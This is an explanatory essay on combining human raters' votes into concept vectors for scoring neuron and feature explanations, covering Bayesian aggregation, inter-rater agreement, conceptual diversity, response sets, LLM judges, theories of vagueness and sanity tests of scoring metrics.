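Researchers who ask several people whether a label fits an input must combine the answers into one number for the concept vector. How they should do this depends on why the answers differ. A vote cast by clicking on the wrong picture should be ignored, but a split over a borderline picture is informative, and a method that corrects it loses that information. One of the most careful studies to collect such votes for neuron explanations treats every split as rater error.

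### A thousand explanations for $2,160

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, compared automatic methods for explaining neurons in two image-recognition networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. (An earlier version of this study gave the $600 estimate for labeling a full dataset for one neuron and one explanation.) They applied the five methods that did best in an automated test to 100 random neurons per network, which gave 1,000 pairs of a neuron and an explanation. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an explanation with 15 images at a time and selected those that contained the concept. For each pair, three people rated each of 180 images. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the combined ratings and the neuron's activity.

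If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, 180 random images will probably contain no example of it. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, an existing model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, to estimate where each concept was present. They sampled more heavily from images likely to contribute most to the correlation, then gave less weight to images that were more likely to be selected, to keep the estimate unbiased. This cut the number of images needed about 13-fold, and a better way of combining votes cut the number of ratings per image about threefold. Together, these changes reduced the cost from around $90,000 to $2,160.

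The researchers tested how reliable raters are on ten ResNet-50 neurons, with 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image. The images came from ImageNet, where every image already has a category label, so the researchers could check the votes against the labels. They estimated the error rate at about 23%.

At that error rate, false labels would far outnumber correct ones for a rare concept. Suppose that 50 images out of 50,000 show an ibex, and a rater has a 23% chance of getting each image wrong. The rater will correctly mark about 38 ibexes and wrongly mark about 11,500 other images. Raters don't actually mark ibexes in a quarter of all photographs, so the error rate can't be the same for every image, but the example shows why the researchers wanted several votes on each one.

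### Turning three votes into one number

Two ways to combine raters' votes are averaging, which uses the share of raters who said yes, and majority vote, which rounds that share to 0 or 1. If raters err independently 23% of the time, the majority vote of three raters is wrong 13% of the time, and that of nine raters is wrong between 3% and 4% of the time.

The third way uses Bayes' rule. It assumes that the concept either is or isn't present in the image, and that each rater reports the truth with probability 1 − η and the opposite with probability η. Before any votes come in, the concept has a probability π of being present. After y votes for yes and n for no,

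P(present) = π(1 − η)ʸηⁿ ÷ [π(1 − η)ʸηⁿ + (1 − π)ηʸ(1 − η)ⁿ]

The researchers used π = 0.05 when they gave every image the same prior. With that value and η = 0.23, if two of three raters say yes, the numerator is 0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23, or 0.0068. The other term in the denominator is 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77, or 0.0387. The fraction is therefore 0.15, whereas averaging the three ratings gives 0.67.

| Votes for yes | Average | Majority | Bayes, 5% prior | Bayes, 50% prior |
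|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.97 |

The fractions in the Bayesian columns express uncertainty about a hidden yes or no, not degrees of membership. The difference becomes obvious with more raters, because the formula depends only on the gap between the yes and no votes. If 100 people judge whether a monkey is a pet and 60 say yes, the entry is practically 1. If they split 50–50, the votes cancel out and the entry returns to the prior of 0.05. Averaging would give 0.6 and 0.5, which seems a much better description of how people see monkeys.

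The Bayesian method is sensible if there is a fact for the raters to discover. Statisticians have long used models of this type, including a popular one by Dawid and Skene that estimates how often raters miss real cases and how often they raise false alarms. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds estimates of each item's difficulty, how well it discriminates, and how easy it is to guess. One of the paper's two datasets contains judgments about tooth decay in X-rays, and a tooth is usually either decayed or not. The other is about whether one sentence implies another, where real borderline cases seem more likely. The model still infers a consensus category for each item, so it can represent an answer as hard to find but can't represent an item as having no single answer.

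### How much the raters agreed

Raw agreement is a poor guide to how well raters share a concept. If a concept is rare, people who answer "no" to everything will agree almost perfectly. Fleiss's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of raters who give the same answer about an image, averaged over the images. Pₑ is the share of pairs that would agree by chance. If a fraction p of all answers are "yes", Pₑ = p² + (1 − p)². A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose 80% of pairs agree. If 30% of answers are "yes", Pₑ is 0.58 and kappa is 0.52. If only 12% are "yes", Pₑ is 0.79 and kappa drops to 0.05.

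In the test with ten neurons, the crowd's kappa was 0.395. In the main study, it was 0.274 for the ResNet-50 explanations and 0.191 for those of ViT-B-16. Three of the study's authors then rated 150 images for each of the ten test neurons and reached 0.774. More careful raters can evidently agree far better on the same explanations, so much of the crowd's disagreement was avoidable. But the authors also designed the task and work together, so they probably shared an understanding of what "present" means. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from care and how much from that understanding.

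The test figures also show that the crowd's errors were more common on some images than on others. If every rater erred independently on 23% of images of every kind, kappa could be at most (1 − 2 × 0.23)², or 0.29, well below the observed 0.395. Some images may be hard for everybody, raters may miss a concept more often than they report one that is absent, or many raters may read a label differently from the people who labelled ImageNet. Oikarinen and colleagues tried a version of their Bayesian method with a separate error rate for each combination of image and concept, but it recovered the correct scores slightly less well. They suggest that even nine ratings may be too few to estimate so many error rates.

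The choice of method changes the scores a lot. These are the average correlations for ViT-B-16, where the last column replaces the uniform 5% prior with SigLIP's estimate for each image:

| Explanation method | Majority | Bayes, 5% prior | Bayes, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.121 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| DnD | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
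| INVERT | 0.075 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| MAIA | 0.072 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations, which tries to explain a neuron's whole range of activity instead of just the top, comes first in every column, and also for ResNet-50. The researchers call the order "quite consistent", which is fair for the top of the table, but DnD falls from third to last and MAIA rises from last to third. The size of the lead also depends heavily on the prior. On ViT-B-16, the gap between the top two methods could easily be chance with the 5% prior (p = 0.43) but almost certainly isn't with the SigLIP prior (p = 0.004). The study's version of Linear Explanations also used a SigLIP model to choose its concepts, so the SigLIP prior may favour it.

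A ranking of methods can therefore be reliable even if its treatment of disagreement is doubtful, at least for a clear winner, but the score of a single explanation can't. Someone who wants to know whether a neuron responds to ibexes would get very different answers from the second and third columns.

### Four sources of disagreement

Some raters are careless. The researchers paid the study's raters five cents for a task that takes about 15 seconds, or one second per image, although they admitted only people with over 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Lack of knowledge has much the same effect as haste, since few people can tell an ibex from other mountain goats. The researchers warn that non-expert raters may favour simple descriptions over ones that need special knowledge.

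Instructions can also be unclear. If nobody tells raters whether "dog" counts as present when the dog is in a painting or only its tail is visible, they will disagree, even if they would give the same answer once they knew what the researcher wanted. Sometimes the problem is the label itself. MAIA occasionally produced the explanation "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't describe anything a rater could look for in a photograph. *ACORN* (2024), a study of how people and language models rate written explanations, took precautions against both carelessness and unclear instructions. Its raters had to pass a qualification test, and the researchers then used trial rounds to find and fix unclear points in the guidelines before picking the final 28 participants.

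Some cases remain borderline even when raters are careful and the instructions are good. The students who changed their minds about bookends in McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment were answering a plain question about a familiar object. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a task ambiguous if it lacks the context that would reveal what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". More context resolves ambiguity but may not reduce vagueness.

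Finally, people may attach different concepts to the same word. One rater counts whales as fish because they live in the sea, and another doesn't because they are mammals. Both have read the question correctly and answer without hesitation.

### One word, several concepts

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count how many versions of a concept people hold. They gave each of 1,799 people recruited online a single target, either an American politician or an animal such as a finch. Each participant answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?", each twice in the same session.

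When asked twice, people gave the same answer in 88% of cases. Two different people agreed in only 50%, by the study's measure. The 50% figure needs some caution because it can't be a simple count of matching pairs. With two options, such a count can't average much below 50% in a large group, yet the study reports values as low as 33% for some words.

The better evidence comes from sorting the participants into groups. Marti and colleagues used a statistical model that keeps the number of groups small but adds another if the answers differ by more than people's own inconsistency would explain. With samples of up to about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. They then used a method from ecology for estimating how many species a survey has missed, and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in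 the population. Two randomly chosen people had a 14% to 70% chance of falling in the same group, depending on the animal.

A second experiment asked 1,000 people questions like "Is a finch smart?" instead of asking for comparisons, and found similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful.

This result supports only limited conclusions about feature labels, because people who disagree about whether seals are graceful can still pick out the same photographs of seals. Marti and colleagues note that people may also mean different things by "graceful". The experiments show that the ideas people connect with a word vary in stable ways. This variation should affect membership judgments most where those ideas decide the case, as with whether whales are fish. Labels such as "biased rule of thumb"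 or "deception" seem more exposed to it than "ibex", though Marti and colleagues did not test this.

They also asked participants how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. The typical guess was about two-thirds, whether the real share was 80% or close to zero. So a researcher who finds their own label obvious is poorly placed to judge whether others will apply it the same way.

If raters do fall into groups, an average of their votes may match nobody's concept. Suppose half the raters count whales as fish and half don't. The entry for whales is then 0.5, and a feature that is fully inactive on whales looks partly wrong, although it matches the second group's concept. Comparing the feature with each group's votes separately would show the match.

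### Letting raters give more than one answer

A vote share of 0.5 can come from raters who are evenly split between two firm views or from raters who find both answers acceptable. To tell these cases apart, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose asking raters to mark every answer that could reasonably apply instead of forcing them to choose one. The marked answers are the rater's response set, which for a yes-or-no task can be "yes", "no" or both.

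Imagine ten raters and two pictures of monkeys, one in the wild and one in a living room:

| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | "Yes" when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Second picture | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Forced choices give the same results for both pictures. Response sets show that half the raters accept "yes" and half accept "no" for the first picture, while every rater accepts both answers for the second. Guerdan and colleagues use the term "rating indeterminacy" for the second situation, where a single rater regards more than one answer as correct. They prove that, in their model of how people rate, even unlimited forced choices can't reveal the response sets unless the task tells raters what to do when several answers seem right. The simplest fix is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use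 it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

This leaves the decision about borderline cases to whoever uses the ratings. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a content moderator who wants to remove any comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading. Someone searching a model for features related to deception might also want to include doubtful cases, while someone planning to switch a feature off might want only clear ones.

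Raters who use response sets must still judge whether both answers are reasonable, and Hampton's participants were no more consistent about what was "definitely" in a category than about what was in it. Someone who knows only one concept of "fish" will also mark a single answer with full confidence. Response sets can therefore reveal a rater's hesitation, but they can't show that two confident raters mean the same thing. Oikarinen and colleagues, who deliberately tested their method on ImageNet categories with little ambiguity, mention a rating scheme of this kind as a possible improvement.

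### Asking the same person again

Repeated ratings provide a different check. Suppose that a person j says "yes" to a picture with probability pⱼ on any given day, and write p̄ for the average of pⱼ over all raters. Two different people then disagree with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄). One person contradicts their own earlier answer with a probability that averages 2p̄(1 − p̄) − 2V, where V is the variance of pⱼ between people. So

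disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = 2V

If everyone is undecided about the monkey, every pⱼ is 0.5. People disagree with one another half the time and with themselves half the time, so 2V is 0. If there are two equal, firm camps, people still disagree with one another half the time but never with themselves, so 2V is 0.5. A single round of votes looks the same in both cases, however many people take part.

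The pattern across items helps to separate the causes further:

| Source of disagreement | When the same person answers again | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Answers change | On clear cases as well as doubtful ones |
| Unclear instructions | Answers mostly stay the same | Wherever the possible readings differ, until someone clarifies the task |
| Borderline case | Answers often change | On intermediate items |
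| Different concepts | Answers mostly stay the same | On related items together, even after clarification |

Repeating the question alone can't show whether raters disagree because the instruction is unclear or because their concepts differ, since both can produce steady answers. Researchers would also have to reword the task and see whether the disagreement disappears. A careless rater who never selects anything will look steady too, so the task needs some items with obvious answers. Marti and colleagues' participants answered again within one session, so some may have remembered their first choices. If so, 88% overestimates how stable their judgments are from week to week.

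Few studies could repeat every rating, but a sample would be enough. Repeating the ratings for some of the disputed images, and for some clear ones, would show whether averaging over more people brings the vector closer to a shared concept or just mixes several.

### Does a language model settle the matter?

A language model doesn't get bored after fifteen images, and researchers can configure it to give nearly the same answer every time. If disagreement were mostly carelessness, replacing people with a model would remove noise from the ratings. The ImageNet test gives some reason for optimism about plain visual concepts, because an evaluation that used only SigLIP had only about 15% more error than the human study. The researchers recommend the automated evaluation for anyone who can collect fewer than 100 human ratings per pair. But they measured error against ImageNet labels, on categories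 they had picked for their clarity, so the result is little evidence of how such a model handles borderline cases.

When human raters disagree about an input, a model's consistency is no evidence that the case is clear. A single model has to choose an answer even when the case is doubtful, so its answers look like a sharp boundary. Researchers can vary the answers somewhat by raising the randomness of the model's output or by describing a different person in each prompt. They would still need to check that the model's answers split on the same inputs as the human raters' answers, and in similar proportions.

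Comparing a model with people by their forced choices can also be misleading. Suppose people and a model both find a comment borderline, but people tend to click "toxic" when in doubt and the model tends to choose "not toxic". They seem to disagree even though they view the comment the same way. Guerdan and colleagues found that this has a large effect on which model looks best. They compared eight models as judges of toxicity, and Mistral Small agreed best with human response sets but came second to last on forced choices. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which came first on forced choices, was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small. In the final version of their paper, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, they report that judges selected by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by response sets. These models are now old, but the problem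 doesn't depend on how capable a model is.

*ACORN* also measured how agreement changes when the model's rating replaces that of a random human rater. A large drop would be a warning sign. Steady or rising agreement is harder to interpret, because a model that always gives the majority rating would raise agreement while removing any minority concept from the data.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help, since they can share a bias. Ahmed, Sahai and Leong, in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, had 14 language models judge feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The models recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If two models each miss more than 75% of the incorrect feedback, their misses must overlap on more than half of it, and kappa would count that overlap as agreement between raters.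 Judging feedback on code is a different task from applying a concept, but a panel of models that accepts labels too readily could produce a clean concept vector that no group of people would endorse.

Human ratings are therefore still necessary where a label is likely to be vague, though perhaps not many. A researcher could collect response sets from several people on a few hundred inputs, repeat some of the questions a week later, and ask the model to mark every reasonable answer for the same inputs. If the model marks both answers where people do, it can rate the rest of the dataset in their place without hiding the borderline cases. If people split into groups that consistently disagree, the researcher has to decide whose concept the label refers to before any model can apply it.

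## Can a concept with no sharp boundary serve as a standard?

Suppose a researcher has decided whose concept of "pet" a label refers to, and has found careful raters who share it. Some inputs will still be borderline, so a sceptic could argue that scoring against the concept is incoherent:

1. A score against ground truth requires a fact, for each test input, about whether the concept applies.
2. A vague concept supplies no such fact for borderline inputs.
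3. Therefore, a score against a vague concept doesn't measure anything definite.

Better raters wouldn't answer this complaint, because it is about the standard itself. Premise 2 also has respectable support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), most theories that trace vagueness to the meanings of words hold that there is "no fact of the matter" about exactly where a vague word stops applying.

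A more drastic version of the argument is that the concepts themselves are incoherent. A one-day-old human is a child, and it seems that anyone who is a child on one day is still a child the next. But then a person who is 36,500 days old, or nearly 100 years, is also a child. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for "heap". A few philosophers have concluded that words such as "bald" and "heap" apply to nothing, in which case the concept vector for "bald" should contain only zeros. Most think the reasoning has a flaw but disagree about where. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* adds that "vague" is probably vague too, since it is as unclear when twilight begins as when day ends. If so, the claim that vague words are incoherent itself relies on a vague word.

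### Cases that more information would settle

Premise 2 applies to fewer inputs than the raters' votes suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relative borderline cases, which a better method could settle, from absolute ones, which no method could. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. Similarly, raters who disagree about a monkey in a living room might agree once they know whether it lives there. Only absolute borderline cases support premise 2, and it's easy to mistake other cases for them. A snake's tail, for example, begins where its ribs end, even though the question of where it begins sounds unanswerable.

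Researchers could also remove borderline cases by stipulating a definition. Hampton, in *Concepts and Natural Language*, cites drink-driving laws, which replace the vague idea of being "under the influence" with a limit on alcohol in the blood. A rating guideline could likewise define a pet as any animal that sleeps in someone's home. This standard would be sharper, but it would define a different concept. Stipulating that "decapitate" means "remove a head" would not show whether a two-headed man who loses one head has been decapitated in the ordinary sense. Researchers can use a stipulated definition if they also replace the label. If they test a feature against the definition but publish the label "pet", readers will understand the label in its ordinary sense, which the researchers didn't test.

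### Which side is the ground truth?

Premise 1 is wrong about which fact has to be definite, at least if the aim is to describe a feature. Oikarinen and colleagues want an explanation to approximate the function from inputs to activations, so the activation has to be definite. It is, because the network produces a number for the monkey whatever anyone thinks about pets. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise treats a feature description as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves. We then use human judgments only to determine what the words in the hypothesis predict.

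If warm weather is forecast and the thermometer reads 17°C the next day, the temperature is definite, but it may be unclear whether the forecast was right. A vague forecast can still be useful. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains why with the word "tall". Someone who learns that Safia is taller than 173 cm can rule out every height below that. If they learn only that she is tall, they can't strictly rule out any height, but they should think greater heights more likely. In the same way, "this neuron responds to pets" makes activity likely for a dog and unlikely for a bear, but doesn't settle what to expect for a monkey. If the monkey's entry in the concept vector is 0.5, that number can stand for an uncertain prediction about the neuron, even if there is no fact about whether the monkey is a pet.

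The phrase "ground truth" obscures this because researchers, including Oikarinen and colleagues, use it for both the labels in a dataset and the known function of a neuron. The function is known for neurons in the final layer of an image classifier, because training gives each one a category to detect. If the final-layer neuron for "dog" stays inactive on an image of a dog, the neuron is wrong. Neurons in the middle of the network and SAE units have no assigned category, so if a researcher labels one of them "dog" and it stays inactive on an image of a dog, the researcher's label is wrong.

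This reply doesn't help someone who wants to use the feature as a detector. An engineer who monitors a model for deception needs a feature that is active when the model deceives people, so the feature has to match the human concept. For that engineer, premise 1 is right and unclear cases of deception are a real problem.

### How much the clear cases can settle

Even the engineer may not need a definite answer for every input. Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) argues that making a vague sentence more precise should preserve any truth-value it already has. However we sharpen the word "pet", it should still apply to a family dog and not to a wild bear. Only the borderline cases can go either way, and there may be too few of them to affect the conclusion.

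In the earlier example of a neuron that is active on two dogs and a cat, the monkey was the only doubtful picture. The IoU for "pet" falls from 1 to 0.75 if the monkey counts as a pet, but no other explanation scores above 0.67 either way. "Pet" therefore scores highest in both cases, and a researcher who only wants to choose the best explanation doesn't need to decide whether the monkey is a pet.

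This works because the neuron is active on clear pets. Another feature could be active only on three doubtful cases in the test set: a monkey in a living room, a hen in a back garden and a stray cat that the neighbours feed. It could be inactive on a family dog, a bear and a flamingo in the same set.

| Doubtful animals that count as pets | IoU for "pet" | IoU for "animal" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
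| 1 of 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

We can't use the clear cases here to decide which explanation is better. They do show that "pet" isn't a good description, because the feature is inactive on the one undisputed pet. A better label might be "animals that live around people without clearly belonging to them", because it describes the borderline region directly. But that label has unclear cases of its own, so the explanation would still have no sharp boundary.

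Real features may behave like this over part of their range. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) sorted features into five groups by their accuracy on a test of interpretability. The best group stayed accurate from the strongest to the weakest activations, while accuracy dropped more sharply in the other four. The inputs behind weak activations might be borderline cases of the concept or unrelated to it, and the result doesn't show which. Either way, researchers who count only the top activations as "active" will leave out many of the inputs where the label is most doubtful, so their labels will look sharper than they should.

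### One monkey under three theories

Philosophers have three main theories of borderline cases, and each gives a researcher a different target. The earlier monkey example, with the original neuron that is active on two dogs and a cat, can illustrate the differences.

Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On their view, the monkey either is a pet or isn't, so premise 2 is false. Timothy Williamson, a prominent epistemicist, thinks a word's use determines its boundary, but that we know neither the full pattern of use nor the rule by which it determines the boundary. The correct IoU is therefore either 1 or 0.75, and we can't find out which.

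Williamson's account and the Bayesian method of combining votes both assume a hidden yes or no. But the method becomes more confident with every extra vote for the leading answer, and his account gives no reason for such confidence near the boundary. He argues that we can know something is blue only if things of very slightly different colours are blue too. This condition fails close to the boundary, so even a correct answer there is lucky. We couldn't know from sixty votes out of a hundred for "pet" whether the monkey is a pet.

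Hampton has a further objection to epistemicism. If there is an exact height at which a man becomes tall, it is unclear whether Scottish and New Zealand speakers of English share it. If each dialect has its own, we can ask the same about smaller and smaller groups, until every speaker has their own boundary without knowing where it is.

Supervaluationists, following Fine, consider all the permissible ways of making a vague word precise. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "The monkey is a pet" is neither, so premise 2 is correct. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because many statements about the score are true on all of them, such as "The IoU is at least 0.75" and "'pet' is a better explanation than 'dog'". "The IoU is exactly 1" is neither true nor false. A researcher should then report a range of scores and trust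 only the conclusions that hold throughout it.

One problem with the theory is that it makes "there is a last day of childhood" true, although it is not true of any particular day that it is the last. Another is that "permissible" has unclear cases of its own, so the ends of the range are somewhat vague too.

List, Égré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, give a reason to accept those costs. They treat each way of drawing the line as a perspective with its own verdicts and ask how to combine the verdicts into one. Majority voting, which researchers often use for concept vectors, can produce contradictions even if every rater is consistent:

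| | Is it exotic? | Is it a pet? | Is it exotic and a pet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

List and colleagues prove that supervaluationism is the only method of combining verdicts from different perspectives that meets five conditions. The method must work for any combination of consistent and complete verdicts, and anything that follows from sentences it counts as true must also count as true. If all perspectives agree about everything, the result must be their shared view. The result for each sentence must depend only on the verdicts about that sentence, and every perspective must be able to make a difference. Getting a definite yes or no for every sentence, including borderline ones, requires giving up at least one condition. Giving up the last one leaves a single perspective that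 determines every result. The epistemic theory has this structure and adds that we don't know which perspective is the right one. The proof doesn't show that supervaluationism is true, since someone could reject one of the other conditions.

Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, so the monkey could be a pet to degree 0.5. That would be a fact about the monkey, though not a yes-or-no fact. Putting 0.5 into the unmodified IoU formula gives a score of 3 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.86.

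It is hard to say where the 0.5 comes from. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (2013) notes that giving "this man is tall" one exact degree of truth is a very strong assumption, because it rules out every situation in which the degree is even slightly different. When a concept has several dimensions, it may not even be possible to rank the cases. If one reddish patch is closer to red in hue and another is brighter, perhaps neither is redder. Hampton replies that people could once have said the same about temperature. Before thermometers, it would have sounded absurd to call something hot to degree 0.85 and not 0.91, but scientists then learned to measure heat. He admits that nobody yet has a comparable theory of measurement for category membership, and he warns against using vote shares instead.

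Evidence about how people talk doesn't clearly favour either of the last two theories. In an experiment by Alxatib and Pelletier that Hampton describes, 54% of participants accepted that a man of borderline height was "tall and not tall". Supervaluationists have to count that sentence as false, whereas in standard fuzzy logic it can be half true. But if Joe is an inch taller than Ken and both are borderline, "Ken is tall and Joe is not tall" should surely be false, but standard fuzzy logic makes it roughly half true.

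| Theory | Is the monkey a pet? | IoU for "pet" | Where the sceptic's argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Yes or no, but nobody can know which | Either 1 or 0.75 | Premise 2: there is a hidden fact |
| Supervaluationism | Neither true nor false | 0.75 on some lines, 1 on others | Premise 1: the score can have definite limits without a fact for every input |
| Degree theory | To degree 0.5, say | About 0.86 | Premise 2: there is a fact, but it is a matter of degree |

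A researcher can judge a feature without waiting for philosophers to choose between these theories. "Pet" scores higher than its rivals on all three, and the correct score lies between 0.75 and 1 whichever theory is right, so it is safest to report that range. A single number such as 0.86 is more convenient, but the researcher then has to justify the 0.5 used to calculate it.

### Concepts that move with the context

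For many words, the whole category shifts with the situation, whereas a range of scores assumes one concept with a blurred edge. List and colleagues mention a 19th-century court case in New York in which an inspector of fish oil demanded payment for inspecting whale oil. The defendant argued that whales are mammals, so their oil isn't fish oil. He lost because the court took "fish" in its everyday sense, which at the time included sea creatures in general. A biology class would have decided the other way. Judgments can also depend on who is judging. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old will differ about who is old, and people's own height affects whom they call tall.

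Researchers should keep votes for different senses apart, as they would for raters who hold different concepts, by putting the context into the explanation ("fish, in the biological sense") and collecting a vector for each sense. Some vagueness will remain, because even in a fixed context a speaker can stop applying a word at several different points. In the philosopher Diana Raffman's example of ballerinas in 2024, a competent speaker going down through the ages from 60 could stop calling them "old" at 33, 32 or 31.5 without making a mistake. Researchers should therefore expect a range of scores from each vector, with a wider range for vaguer concepts.

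### Words that are poor instruments

A harder objection to answer is that a word may be a poor standard however the feature behaves. Suppose that two groups of raters disagree about 30 of 100 pictures. A yes-or-no feature can match only one group on each of those 30, so its average agreement with the two groups can't exceed 85%. If a feature reaches 85%, a researcher who doesn't know how often the groups agree might blame it for the missing 15%, even though no yes-or-no feature could do better.

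Words can vary even when people see the objects in much the same way. Hampton describes a study in which Barbara Malt and her colleagues showed 60 containers, such as cups, cans and juice boxes, to speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese. The groups' judgments of how similar the containers were correlated above 0.90, but their groupings by name correlated at only 0.35 to 0.55. A feature that followed the similarities perfectly could therefore match the words of at least some of these languages badly. Its low score would reflect the history of the vocabulary and would not show that the feature is incoherent or that it groups things in a way people find strange.

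### What the score is supposed to measure

In psychology, a measure has "construct validity" if it measures what it is meant to measure. A vocabulary test may give the same result every week and still be a poor test of intelligence. Whether a match with human labels is a valid measure also depends on what a researcher wants to learn from it.

The labels are most useful for testing explanations. A feature's activation is a definite fact that the label can be used to predict, and a range of scores can show how much the prediction depends on borderline cases. The test also needs other explanations and other features for comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* stresses that a description has to distinguish the intended property from its alternatives, and mentions testing whether the same description also fits unrelated features. Vague labels seem especially likely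 to fail this test, because raters can stretch a phrase such as "abstract ideas" to cover almost anything.

Vote shares are also a valid record of how people use a word. If seven out of ten raters say that the monkey is a pet, that is a definite fact about those raters, even if there is no fact about whether the monkey is a pet. Hampton suggests that when people judge how far something belongs to a category, they may be estimating how comfortable they would be using the word, which should roughly follow the share of speakers who would agree. A researcher who asks whether a feature follows English speakers' use of "pet" therefore satisfies premise 1 without settling what a pet is. The answer applies only to the kind of people who took part and the question they answered.

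The labels are enough to judge a detector only after someone has chosen a cutoff for borderline cases, a choice that Guerdan and colleagues call a policy decision. Civil Comments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity, uses a cutoff of 0.5. A stricter moderator could reasonably choose 0.2, and studying the word "toxic" further would not show that either cutoff is wrong. Once the cutoff is set, every comment that raters have scored has a definite label, and it makes sense to say that a feature missed a toxic comment. But the feature has passed or failed only under that policy, so someone with a different cutoff would have to test it again.

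Human labels are least reliable as a measure of whether a feature is interpretable at all. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) criticises Bau and colleagues' method for equating interpretability with alignment to a fixed list of human concepts. People might quickly see what a feature's inputs have in common even if no label on the list fits. When a label is vague, a low score may also be due to the word. Before attributing a low score to the feature, researchers should check how well one group of raters predicts another group's answers on the same inputs. If people can't predict each other's use of a word, a feature that can't predict it either may still be interpretable.

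## How can a feature be scored against a graded concept?

Six items are enough to show how much a score can depend on one borderline case. Suppose that ten raters say whether each item is furniture, and a researcher compares their votes with the activity of two features:

| | Chair | Table | Lamp | Bookends | Rug | Cucumber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" votes | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
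| Feature A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Feature B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Feature A follows the votes almost exactly, while feature B is fully active on four items and inactive on the other two. To calculate IoU, the researcher counts a feature as active when its activation is above 0.6, so A is active on the chair, the table and the lamp. The vote on the bookends is tied, and the scores depend on how the researcher counts the tie. If a tie counts as "yes", the raters' furniture is the same four items that activate B, so B scores 1 and A scores 0.75. If a tie counts as "no", A scores 1 and B scores 0.75.

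Oikarinen and colleagues have used both rules in different papers. An odd number of raters would prevent ties, but seven raters could still split four to three in either direction, with the same effect on the scores. The activity threshold matters just as much. If it were 0.4, A and B would be active on the same four items and would have the same IoU under any rule for ties.

### Testing the metrics themselves

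Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity tests for metrics, the formulas that turn an activation vector and a concept vector into a score. Both tests start with a neuron and a concept that describes it well. In the missing-labels test, each 1 in the concept vector has a 50% chance of becoming a 0. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. In the extra-labels test, random 0s become 1s until the number of 1s roughly doubles, which imitates a label that is too broad.

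Either change makes the concept a worse description of the neuron, so the score should drop. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on eight sets of units from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A metric passes if its score drops noticeably (by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of neurons in every version of the tests. These are some of the results for real units:

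| Metric | Score drops when labels are missing | Score drops when there are extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Of the 18 metrics in the table, the last five pass, eleven fail and two give mixed results. F1 combines precision and recall, and always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU because F1 = 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU). AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall across every possible cutoff for the concept values. Cosine similarity is Pearson correlation without subtracting the averages.

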